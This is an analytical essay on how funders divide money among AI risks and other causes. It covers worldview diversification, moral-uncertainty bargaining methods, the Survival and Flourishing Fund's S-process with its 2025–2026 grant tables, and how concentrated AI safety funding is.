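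If Karnofsky's guess held at every scale, the best plan would be to give slightly over half the money to the leading worldview and about 5% to each of the others, for a total of nearly 16X, which beats both backing one worldview and splitting evenly. Putting everything into the leading worldview beats an even split once it is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, so his argument also needs his judgement that the plausible worldviews have roughly similar expected value. He based that judgement on deep doubt about how to calculate expected value, and on the fact that every worldview has reasonable critics who know the arguments for it.

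He thought that hidden errors strengthened the case for splitting the money. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is actually worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. A funder that splits its money across all ten is certain to give some to the 1,000X worldview. A funder that backs only its best guess has a one in ten chance of picking that worldview, and on average does about a fifth as much good.

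The weak point of this argument is its guess about when returns diminish. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year, over the next decade or so, could pay for the best opportunities in a cause such as AI risk. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is far higher, at $351 million. Either the point of diminishing returns has moved as the field has grown, or Coefficient is well past it. A funder that uses this argument to divide its money should re-estimate the returns often.

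Karnofsky's second argument treats worldviews as people whose different values no evidence could reconcile. He asks what they would agree to behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knew who would be rich. They might well agree that whoever ended up with vastly more money should give some to each of the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By his 10-to-2 guess, each person would lose about half of what she could achieve for her own cause if she became rich, but would gain far more than that if somebody else did. A donor torn between several sets of values could apply the same agreement within her own budget.

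His third argument was option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. Before a funder can greatly expand its work on a cause, it has to hire specialists and learn who is competent. If it has already worked on the cause for years, it can expand quickly when the evidence changes. Karnofsky had himself changed his mind about AI. Three months earlier, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) had put the potential risks from advanced AI first on its list.

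Keeping such an option open takes few staff. In the last part of the essay, now hosted by Coefficient Giving, Karnofsky reported a huge benefit from having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who know enough to challenge her. He expected each further hire to add less. This slightly weakens the argument from specialisation, since a funder can get most of the benefit of dedicated staff in several causes at once.

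He also listed some smaller benefits. A funder that works on many causes can advise donors with different priorities, and journalists can more easily see what it cares about. Staff can apply lessons from one cause to another and are less likely to lose heart when a cause makes no visible progress. If a funder makes ten long-shot bets and they all fail, it has some evidence that its judgement is poor, whereas a single failure would tell it almost nothing.

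Karnofsky thought this approach made no sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

### Ways of setting the shares

The 2016 essay did not settle how much money each worldview should get. At the time, Open Philanthropy mostly funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply. It could do this because it had enough money for every grant that met its standard. In a January 2018 update, Open Philanthropy considered dividing the money into buckets, each with its own worldview and criteria for a good grant. Karnofsky started with equal buckets, but called them a "blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty" and proposed several adjustments.

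One adjustment was for credence, the probability that a funder assigns to a worldview. The funder might estimate how likely it would be to endorse the worldview after long reflection, and give that worldview a matching share of the money. Another adjustment was for stakes. If a worldview has only a 20% chance of being right, but its opportunities would then be 1,000 times as good as its rival's, there is a case for giving it more than 20% of the money. Karnofsky expected to compromise between the two adjustments, because following the stakes alone would give nearly all the money to whichever worldview had the highest stakes.

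Karnofsky also imagined the worldviews making deals. One that prioritises the distant future and one that prioritises people alive today might agree that the first gets more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing in the next century turns out to be above some figure, and less if it is below another. Both could expect to gain, since each would have more money when it could use it best. A funder could then act on the deals that the worldviews would have made before anyone knew the facts. He suggested that the same sense of fairness might favour a worldview that the rest of philanthropy ignores.

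A further principle is to avoid missing exceptional opportunities. Karnofsky imagined a donor who thinks helping hens has the highest expected value, but who finds a way to improve two million years of human life for $1 million. This would do 1,000 times as much good as the usual human charity but, by the donor's own estimate, less than half as much as further spending on hens. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for taking the opportunity anyway. The first few million dollars for a neglected worldview might often be an opportunity of this kind, because they pay for staff and the best projects.

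As of 2018, more than half the money would likely go to improving the long-term future, including work on AI, and about 10% to "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't rely on exotic reasoning. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year.

*Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It now relies mainly on incommensurability, the idea that some kinds of good can't be compared on a shared scale. Coefficient calls the incommensurability of moral views controversial. It says it generally sets each worldview's share of the money by how credible it finds that worldview overall, but concedes that it has no precise formula and that the policy will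 fail to do the most good by any single standard.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe a more formal procedure, a moral parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The right choice is whatever this parliament would decide. They favour proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a small group of delegates therefore has votes worth trading, whereas under simple majority rule the delegates of a theory with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else.

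*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) proposes a moral marketplace, which allocates the budget without a vote. Each moral theory is assigned a share equal to the funder's credence in it, and that share can be spent as the theory recommends or used in a deal with other theories. If no deal would be an improvement by any theory's standards, the budget is split in proportion to the credences. If a deal would be better by every theory's standards, the funder adopts it.

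Their central example shows why the deals matter. Jane is torn equally between a theory that favours more people existing and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money, half goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the two gifts cancel out. Malaria nets also do good on both theories, though less than each theory's top charity. In the example, each charity gets a score from +10 to −10 on each theory, and nets get +3 on both. The divided budget scores zero on both theories, while spending everything on nets scores 3 on both.

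### Objections to divided budgets

If every worldview gets an equal share, who gets the money depends on how the funder counts worldviews. The 2018 update began with four, because a donor can care about the long term or the near term and can include animals or leave them out. Equal shares would have given the two long-term views half the budget. Karnofsky merged them because their practical advice overlapped so much, and equal shares would then have given the combined view only a third, even though nothing about the world had changed.

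Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the research group's online moral parliament, describes a similar problem with following one's favourite theory. In its example, a village could clear a forest to grow food, but the monkeys that live there would starve. A theory with 40% credence forbids clearing the forest, and two theories with 30% each recommend it. Following the favourite theory would mean leaving the forest alone, even though 60% of the credence favours clearing it.

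Weighting by credence largely fixes this. If a worldview with 40% credence is split into two with 20% each, their combined share of the budget stays at 40%. But the funder still has to estimate the 40%, and no survey or experiment will measure it. Coefficient can reasonably reply that every funder has this problem. A funder that backs only its best guess commits its entire budget to a judgement that can't be measured either.

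A related objection is that dividing money in proportion to credence usually doesn't give the best expected result. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who favour proportional splitting in many cases, show this with a donor who has 60% credence in a theory that rates deworming five times as highly as soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory with the opposite rating. If the two theories' scores are comparable and value is linear, giving everything to deworming has an expected score of 340, compared with 308 for a 60/40 split. Proportional shares are best only by coincidence, for instance when returns diminish at exactly the right rate.

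The logarithm in the worked example is such a case. If ten times the money did twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would call for a split of about 77/23. A funder can't derive its exact shares from its weights unless it knows the shape of the curve, and nobody has measured that for AI risk. But a moderate error in the split does little harm. In the worked example, a funder that knows A deserves a weight of 0.7 but splits its money evenly does as much good as one that spends about $92 million in the ideal 70/30 split.

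Nuño Sempere's (2023) objection is harder to answer. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, he considers a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year. Because the quality of the available projects changes from year to year, the funder keeps contradicting itself about what a cause is worth. Suppose that in the first year, cause A's best unfunded project would earn 10 points by A's standard, while cause B's weakest funded project earns 2 by B's. By leaving the money with B, the funder treats one B point as worth at least five A points. The next year, A's weakest funded project earns 4 points and B's best unfunded project would earn 6. By leaving the money with A, the funder now treats a B point as worth at most two thirds of an A point.

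If both projects cost $1 million, B could lend A that sum in the first year and take it back in the second. A would gain 6 points overall and B would gain 4. Each gains on its own scale, so being unable to convert one kind of point into the other is not a reason to reject the loan.

Both the 2018 update and the moral marketplace allow trades, which fixes the immediate problem. Sempere considers this a hack, because the terms that imaginary negotiators reach would depend on arbitrary factors such as bargaining skill or stubbornness. He suspects that a funder would do better to ask itself directly how much it values each outcome. He recommends more research on comparing causes, which his employer, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, carries out. He thinks this research would cost less than $10 million, but concedes that estimates of the value of speculative long-term causes are still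 very rudimentary.

The moral marketplace replaces the haggling with a formula, the Nash bargaining solution. It chooses the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Stubbornness no longer matters, and multiplying one theory's scores by 100 changes nothing, so enormous claimed stakes don't give a theory more influence. A donor who thinks extinction is 100 times worse than anything else may not see this as an advantage.

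There is also a practical reply to Sempere. The 2018 update defended stable budgets because specialists need to plan, and because people who understand a grant in one field rarely understand the alternatives in another. Comparing every grant with every other would take a great deal of staff time. If buckets A and B could each move money between years, they would capture all the gains in the example without trading, although A would have to borrow from its own future budget. Stable budgets with some freedom to save and lend seem better than either rigid annual shares or making all grants compete afresh every year.

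### Do AI risks need separate budgets?

Worldview diversification is a much less convincing reason to split money between AI risks than between malaria and hen welfare. Coefficient itself puts global catastrophic risks under a single worldview. Loss of control and engineered pathogens threaten the same people in similar ways, and grantmakers who rank them differently mostly disagree about facts. Rethink Priorities notes that theories are easier to put on a common scale when they agree about what is valuable. Karnofsky merged two long-term worldviews in 2018 because one measure, the odds of civilisation reaching a healthy and robust state, worked for both. The same measure could cover concentration of power, which might do permanent damage without killing anybody.

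The veil of ignorance is also a much weaker argument for splitting the money when people share a goal but disagree about the facts. People with different values might want a guaranteed share for each of their causes, but people who share a goal would rather agree to spend the money according to whichever view proves right, and to pay for research that would settle the disagreement.

Two AI subjects look more like separate worldviews. One is the welfare of AI systems. As with hens, the work could be hugely important or worthless, depending on whether these systems have interests that count, so Longview's separate fund for digital minds makes sense. The other is present harms, at least for donors who regard discrimination as an injustice that no reduction in future risk could offset. The division is less clear for donors who want to help people alive today. The 2018 update points out that benefits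 to the current generation alone could justify enough work on catastrophic risks.

Diminishing returns apply between AI risks, but methods that help with more than one risk change the best split. Better computer security can keep a criminal from stealing a model and also keep the model from copying itself elsewhere. A team that has built tests for hacking ability can reuse some of its tools in tests for deception. In the worked example without other donors, if every dollar spent on either risk also helps the other as much as 20 cents spent on it directly, the best split moves from 70/30 to 80/20. If more than about 43 cents carries over, the whole budget should go to A, because B already gets enough help from A's projects. A funder that wants to cover several risks may therefore do better by looking for methods that help with many of them than by giving each risk its own budget.

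A different problem arises when both risks depend on the same researchers. If the same 200 people could work on either, a large grant for A will partly pay people to leave B, and more money for B will hire some of them back. The funder could spend heavily on both and get little more research in total. Adjusting the split wouldn't help, but training new researchers would, and so would higher pay if it attracted people from other fields.

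Sometimes work on one AI risk makes another worse. A funder worried about concentration of power might support a campaign for the free release of powerful models, so that no company controls them all. If it also worries about pathogens, it might support a campaign to restrict the same releases. It would then be like Jane, who pays for both fertility treatment and contraception. Kaczmarek and colleagues' argument for proportional splitting relies on the options being independent, and here they aren't. Before paying for either campaign, the funder should look for something that would help with both risks, such as outside inspection of the companies that build the models.

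Of Karnofsky's arguments, option value applies best here, since the ranking of the risks may change as AI systems change. But it supports keeping some expertise on each risk, which costs far less than giving each a fixed percentage of the grants. A funder could employ one specialist on concentration of power for years while giving the subject very little money, and spend more if she found evidence that justified it.

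## How much does the assessor's view change which projects are funded?

A funder's ranking of AI risks matters in practice only if people with different rankings would have funded different projects. The cleanest test would be to give several assessors with different views the same applications and the same budget, without letting them see each other's choices. No AI funder seems to have done this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest, because it has assessors with different outlooks review the same pool of applications and publishes what each group recommended.

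The two latest main rounds allow different comparisons. In 2025, all the money came from Jaan Tallinn, and three groups of assessors advised him on how to spend it. In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz also put money into the pool, and the published list gives each donor's share of every grant.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants through the S-process (S for "simulation"), which Tallinn developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Donors agree on the assessors for each round and keep the final say over the grants, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

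Tallinn's views have some influence before the assessors read anything. Applicants normally need a preliminary award from a "speculator" picked by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Speculators weigh the fund's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications assessors evaluated in past rounds had won one of these awards.

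Each assessor then enters a marginal value curve for each application she has looked at. In the version that past assessors have described, she sets how much good the first dollar would do, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how the curve bends in between. The assessors meet several times to argue about the applications they disagree on, and revise their curves as they go. The donor draws similar curves for the assessors themselves, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.

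An algorithm then hands out the budget in small steps ($1,000 each in that version). Each $1,000 goes to the assessor whose next $1,000 the donor values most, and she gives it to the application where she thinks it will do the most good. Each payment lowers the value of further money for the same application, whichever assessor it came from. At the end, the donor can adjust the amounts and fund projects that the process turned down.

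Suppose two assessors, Ada and Ben, each have $600,000 to divide among the same three applications. Ada values the first dollar for a campaign to pause AI development at 10 points and sees no value in an audit of hiring software. Ben sees no value in the campaign and values the first dollar for the audit at 8 points. Both give a computer-security project 6 points. Every value above zero falls by 2 points for each $100,000 the project receives. The table gives the resulting grants in thousands of dollars.

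| How the money is allocated | Campaign | Audit | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process, $300,000 each | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| S-process, $500,000 to Ada and $100,000 to Ben | 350 | 100 | 150 |
| S-process, $100,000 to Ada and $500,000 to Ben | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Averaging their curves first | 260 | 160 | 180 |

When Ada and Ben have equal budgets, the security project gets the least money, even though it is the only one they both like, because neither of them likes it best. Averaging their curves before spending anything would nearly double its grant. If both had to approve every grant, it would be the only project funded. If the donor moves most of the budget from Ada to Ben, the campaign's grant falls from $350,000 to $100,000, though neither of them has changed their mind about any project.

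Grant records from this process are easy to misread. Ada values the security project at 6, but when budgets are equal she gives it nothing, because the campaign is always at least as good a use of her money. Someone who saw only her grants might conclude that she thought the security project was worthless.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process so that a grant doesn't need majority support. It generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Assessors may publicly dissociate themselves from a recommendation, but this doesn't cancel it. At least two did so over a company called Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

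### One donor and three tracks in 2025

Twelve assessors took part in the 2025 round. Six worked on the Main track and three on each of two special tracks, Fairness (empowering the disempowered) and Freedom (avoiding concentrations of authority). Applicants could flag their projects for either special track, but every assessor could consider every eligible application.

The round's recommended grants totalled $34.33 million. Main assessors accounted for $14.97 million, Freedom assessors for $13.99 million and Fairness assessors for $1.80 million. The other $3.58 million came from a simulated average assessor, which the software created by averaging all the assessors' curves with equal weight. These eight grants show how far the tracks could differ (in thousands of dollars, rounded).

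| Grantee | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| FAR AI, a technical research group | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| METR, which measures what AI systems can do | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
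| The Future Society, a policy organisation | 0 | 336 | 0 | 0 | 336 |
| MATS, the training programme | 289 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 289 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | 0 | 0 | 195 | 0 | 195 |

Only METR and FAR AI received money from all three tracks. Of the 88 grants in the full list, 33 had support from just one track (19 from Freedom, 11 from Main and three from Fairness), 46 from two and nine from all three. The simulated average also contributed to three of the 33 single-track grants.

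The 33 grants had the backing of only one track each, which suggests that the assessors' views affected which projects were funded. But most of these grants were small, and together they came to about $5.5 million, or 16% of the money. The rest went to projects that assessors on at least two tracks were willing to fund.

That makes the tracks look more united than they were, because the second track often gave very little. For instance, PIBBSS, a research organisation that also trains researchers, received $1,002,000 from Freedom and $12,000 from Main. In 51 of the 88 grants, a single track supplied at least 90% of what the three tracks gave. These grants totalled about $16.5 million, nearly half the round. The assessors' views seem to have affected the size of grants more than which projects were funded.

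The simulated average is a rough guide to what the assessors would have funded by consensus, and it is quite different from what the enthusiasts funded. Under the average, MIRI, SecureDNA, PIBBSS and a policy centre at RAND would have received nothing, though each received more than $1 million from the tracks. FAR AI, GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would together have received 42% of the money. Averaging had a similar effect in the example of Ada and Ben, where it moved money towards the project that both liked but neither ranked first.

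Some of this difference has causes other than the assessors' opinions. Once the Freedom assessors had given MIRI $1.56 million, another dollar for MIRI was worth less on every curve, including the average. Matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere, also affected the results because the algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted them. GovAI and FAR AI both agreed to a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, which may be one reason the simulated average favoured them so strongly. At that rate, GovAI would have to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000.

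### Why the tracks disagreed

The gap over MIRI, the most striking in the table, is weak evidence that worldviews drive grants. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the six Main assessors. In an earlier round, assessors could not recommend money where they had a conflict of interest. If the same rule applied in 2025, MIRI's most likely supporters on the Main track couldn't give it anything. The Freedom assessors may have noticed that nobody else was going to fund MIRI properly and made up the difference.

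One assessor's description of his priorities provides better evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that as a Freedom assessor he concentrated on groups that help ensure AI doesn't kill everyone. He saw the most value in organisations that influence the policies of governments and AI companies, and in unconventional technical research such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. These priorities fit the large Freedom grant to MIRI, which has worked on agent foundations for years, but they have no obvious connection with the track's official theme.

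Mowshowitz also gave low priority to training new researchers, partly because he expected other assessors to fund it. The Freedom track gave MATS nothing, while the Main track gave it $289,000, but he may not have objected to the Main track's grant. When assessors divide up work this way, their grants can make it look as if they disagree deeply. His priorities also didn't fully determine his track's grants, which included $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, a program that helps newcomers start research.

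The track labels are also loose because assessors recommended grants outside their own tracks so often that the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls the distinctions "less meaningful". Applications flagged only for fairness received $3.6 million, twice what the Fairness assessors recommended in total, so other assessors must have recommended at least half of it. The Freedom assessors recommended $13.99 million, but applications flagged for freedom received only $11.82 million from all assessors combined, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom assessors' recommendations went to applications not flagged for freedom.

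Assessors also differ in ways other than how they rank risks. One may know a project's founder, distrust universities or prefer small teams, and these differences can affect several rounds when the same people return. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its successor record show that Mowshowitz and Nell Watson sat on the Freedom track in both 2024 and 2025, and that Irene Solaiman was a Fairness assessor in both years. With only three people on a track, one person's contacts could explain many of the choices that seem to reflect the track's philosophy.

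Assessors probably rely more on their general beliefs about which kinds of work are useful when they don't have time to study each proposal in detail. Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. He says relying heavily on rules of thumb was inevitable.

A similar comparison is possible for an earlier round, in the second half of 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and another programme, Lightspeed Grants, used different assessors. Tallinn was the largest donor to both, and their applicants were similar. Lightspeed organised $9.62 million of the $21.29 million expected from that round, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. But where the two programmes' awards overlapped, SFF counted the shared amount as Lightspeed's, so the totals can't show how far the assessors agreed.

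### The donor decides how much each assessor counts

The three tracks' budgets were very unequal and differed greatly from the fund's plans. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2–4 million each, but Freedom assessors recommended about $14 million and Fairness assessors less than $2 million. The average was about $4.7 million per Freedom assessor, $2.5 million per Main assessor and $600,000 per Fairness assessor.

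Tallinn may have trusted the Freedom assessors' judgement more, or they may have found more projects worth funding. The S-process combines the donor's curves for the assessors with the assessors' curves for the projects, so either could produce the same totals. The effect on applicants was large in any case. If the Freedom track had stopped at $4 million and shrunk all its grants in proportion, it would have given MIRI about $450,000 instead of $1.56 million. (The algorithm wouldn't really shrink grants evenly, and other assessors might have stepped in.)

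Tallinn wants restrictions on AI, and his published list of them includes speed limits, off-switches, labelling requirements and committees with a veto. Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* reported in 2023 that he thought the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power that developers may use to train new models. He has also called for slower AI development until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

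Some of the largest 2025 grants fit these priorities well. One went to MIRI, whose leaders want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. But the assessors also recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA and $750,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus, neither of which exists to slow AI down. The assessors therefore seem to do more than carry out Tallinn's list.

The influence of his list is also hard to isolate because, besides giving the assessors and speculators his priorities as guidance, he helps choose them, decides how much weight each assessor gets, and can change the final amounts. If he picks people who already share his worries, they may recommend much the same projects without consulting his priorities. The assessors would still be choosing freely, but an outsider could learn little from their choices about what a different donor's assessors would do.

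The range of subjects was narrow to begin with. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the round's grantees by their main cause and found that about 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The three tracks disagreed about MIRI and GovAI, but nearly all their disagreements were about how to deal with AI. An assessor who thought malaria was more important would have found very little to support.

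In 2026 the fund tried to widen the range with separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with an estimated $2–4 million each. The organisers want these rounds to reach projects that may not have found support before. Each round has its own specialist assessors and requires an extra application form. The organisers thus seem to think that new assessors wouldn't change the results enough without new applicants as well.

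### Two donors and one pool in 2026

The published grants of the 2026 Main Round include about $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share includes $9.0 million in matching pledges. The table compares the two donors' contributions to five grantees, in thousands of dollars.

| Grantee | Tallinn, direct | Tallinn, matching pledge | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | 1,017 | 0 | 480 |
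| Dovetail, an agent foundations group | 19 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | 178 | 493 | 3,011 |
| METR | 775 | 1,426 | 0 |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 31 | 0 | 896 |

The two donors distributed their money very differently. Of the 115 grants on the list, 70 include money from both men and 45 include only Tallinn's. Those 45 account for about $15.0 million, or 44% of what he gave. In 16 of the 70 shared grants, one donor gave at least ten times as much as the other, counting Tallinn's pledges in full.

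The comparison over PauseAI Global matches what Tallinn has said in public, since he gave the campaign about twice as much as Moskovitz did. But Moskovitz's $480,000 was also a substantial sum, so a group that wants to halt frontier development didn't depend on a donor with Tallinn's priorities. Nor was the campaign at the top of Tallinn's own list. He gave more to six others, led by Oath Technologies with $2.7 million, METR with $2.2 million and Atlas Computing with $2.0 million. (Measuring AI systems may still serve his priorities, because a speed limit is hard to enforce if nobody can tell how capable a model is.)

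The two donors may agree more than the table suggests. In 2025, when Tallinn was the only donor, he funded recommendations of $754,000 for SecureBio and $1.5 million for SecureDNA. In 2026 he gave them $31,000 and $30,000, while Moskovitz gave $896,000 and $662,000. Tallinn or the new assessors may have lost interest in biosecurity, but it seems at least as likely that Moskovitz's money met most of the need. Moskovitz's funding may also explain why Tallinn gave Dovetail only $19,000.

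Moskovitz's absence from METR's grant is also weak evidence of his opinion, because he gives most of his money through Good Ventures. Tallinn uses other channels too. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, while the fund's main round that year was expected to distribute $19.86 million. If a donor has already supported an organisation directly, a small S-process grant may mean only that the organisation needs less additional money.

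One of Moskovitz's grants suggests that a funder's choice of advisers can affect which projects get money. The round recommended $785,000 of his money for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Good Ventures, which he co-founded, has declined to fund some conservative groups that work on AI policy. The think tank may not have been one of them, but if it was, Moskovitz's money went to a different kind of project when other people advised him.

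### Scarcity gives the assessor more influence

An assessor's view has less effect when there is enough money for every good application. Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants when he first served as an assessor in 2021, so most projects that passed a basic standard could expect a grant, and their ranking didn't matter much. He found plenty of worthy causes in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them.

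Tallinn noticed the same change and introduced matching pledges partly because the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested". He hoped the pledges would encourage applicants to look for other donors. In a crowded round, two assessors who agree that 100 projects are good may still fund quite different halves of the list. The 2025 grants therefore probably show a larger effect of assessors' views than the 2021 grants would have.

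The published lists also leave out the applicants who might tell us most about that effect. The 2025 table includes a project that got $30,000 from one track and nothing from the others, but not one that just missed the standard on every track, even though a different assessor might have given it $1 million.

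## What happens when one funder dominates the field?

A funder with a firm view does little damage to a field with many other funders, because the applicants it rejects can go elsewhere. If a single funder supplies most of the money, a laboratory it rejects may have to close. Other donors can keep the field varied only if they have enough money to support work that the main funder rejects.

The earlier two-risk model gives a rough idea of how much is enough. One funder has $100 million and wants the field's money split 70/30 between A and B. A second funder wants 30/70, so it gives everything to B. The first then adjusts its grants to bring the combined split as close to 70/30 as it can. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

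| Second funder's budget, all to B | First funder gives A | First funder gives B | Split of the combined money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 23 | 70/30 |
| 30 | 91 | 9 | 70/30 |
| 43 | 100 | 0 | 70/30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50/50 |

Until the second funder has about $43 million, its opinion doesn't affect how the field's money is split between A and B. Its money makes the field bigger, but every dollar it gives to B lets the larger funder move some of its own money to A. Real funders don't adjust this precisely. The result also doesn't hold for subjects the larger funder refuses to support, because it has no money there to withdraw. A small funder therefore has the most influence over those subjects.

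Having several funders also protects a field from mistakes, provided the funders make different ones. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, a field with one funder loses 30% of its good projects. With three funders who judge independently, it loses less than 3%. If all three follow the same adviser, the field loses 30% again.

By the same arithmetic, having many funders is riskier when a project could do harm. If each of three independent funders has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the publication of dangerous biological data, the chance that at least one will do so is 27%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A single careful funder would be safer here. But the worst result of most AI projects is wasted money, so the case for several funders is usually stronger.

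### How concentrated is the money?

Published figures for Coefficient Giving's spending on AI risk differ by a factor of six, mainly because they cover different things. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article on the funding of independent AI safety groups, says that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, which it puts at 30–40% of all tracked funding from any source. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders* gives the same $336 million but calls it about 60% of external funding. These shares imply different totals for the field, roughly $840 million to $1.1 billion from the first source and $560 million from the second.

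The $336 million is also too low for a current total. Coefficient's own figures for AI safety, security and training are $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, which add up to $519 million in two years. Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient's 2024 spending at about $50 million, less than a third of what Coefficient reports. That is close to the roughly $40 million that Coefficient's technical team granted that year, so the lower count may leave out most policy work and training. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* is also unreliable on this point, because it later gives $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. That total is about $7 billion, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

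At the high end, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, attributes about $2.03 billion to Coefficient in a map published in October 2026. Fortune (2025) described her work as covering a network of think tanks, nonprofits and campaigners, including hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. At that time, her total for all the main donors was just over $1 billion. The new figure is plausible. If Coefficient commits the $1 billion it expects to in 2026, its three-year total will exceed $1.5 billion, even without earlier grants.

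People cite larger numbers in political arguments. For example, Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a Bull Moose Project report that puts spending by a network of donors around Coefficient at $5.9 billion. That is nearly as much as Coefficient has given to all causes combined, including malaria and hen welfare, so it can't be the total for Coefficient's AI grants.

A better estimate of Coefficient Giving's share, based on its own data, is 22–37%. In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient wrote that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The AI total would then be $450–750 million, of which Coefficient gave $168 million. Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the share much higher in January 2025, with over half of philanthropic money for AI safety coming from Good Ventures,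 but he was presumably counting a narrower field.

Coefficient's share has probably risen since then. It expects to commit nearly three times as much to AI in 2026 as in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round also grew, to about $64 million, but almost half of that was Dustin Moskovitz's money. The Astralis Foundation will distribute around $10 million through its funding call on middle powers. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute runs with governments, companies and charities, has just over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The OpenAI Foundation is the only newcomer on Coefficient's scale, and AI resilience is just one of its programmes.

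A funder's share of the field can also understate how much individual organisations depend on it. Todd wrote that many groups got around 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* presents this as a sign of how fragile such groups are, though it notes that the tax filing doesn't explain the fall. Redwood kept operating by drawing on its savings, and in November 2025 Coefficient gave it $36 million, more than all its earlier grants to Redwood combined. So the drop may have been only a gap between large grants. Even so, an organisation that relies on one donor for a large grant every few years has good reason to care what that donor thinks.

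### What Good Ventures dropped in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, start no new ones in the near term. It estimated that the affected work made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, particularly for work on global catastrophes.

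Five per cent of a very large budget is a lot of money for a small field. Good Ventures gave more than $600 million in its 2025 financial year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Five per cent of that would be about $30 million, close to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round of $34 million.

The announcement didn't list the sub-causes, but readers inferred that they included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Open Philanthropy itself gave the moral status of digital minds as an example of a subject its staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. According to Todd, Good Ventures had also stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States that feared appearing to speak for an American donor, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement devoted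 to clear reasoning. The last group included LessWrong and MIRI, so the withdrawal affected some of the oldest organisations working on loss of control.

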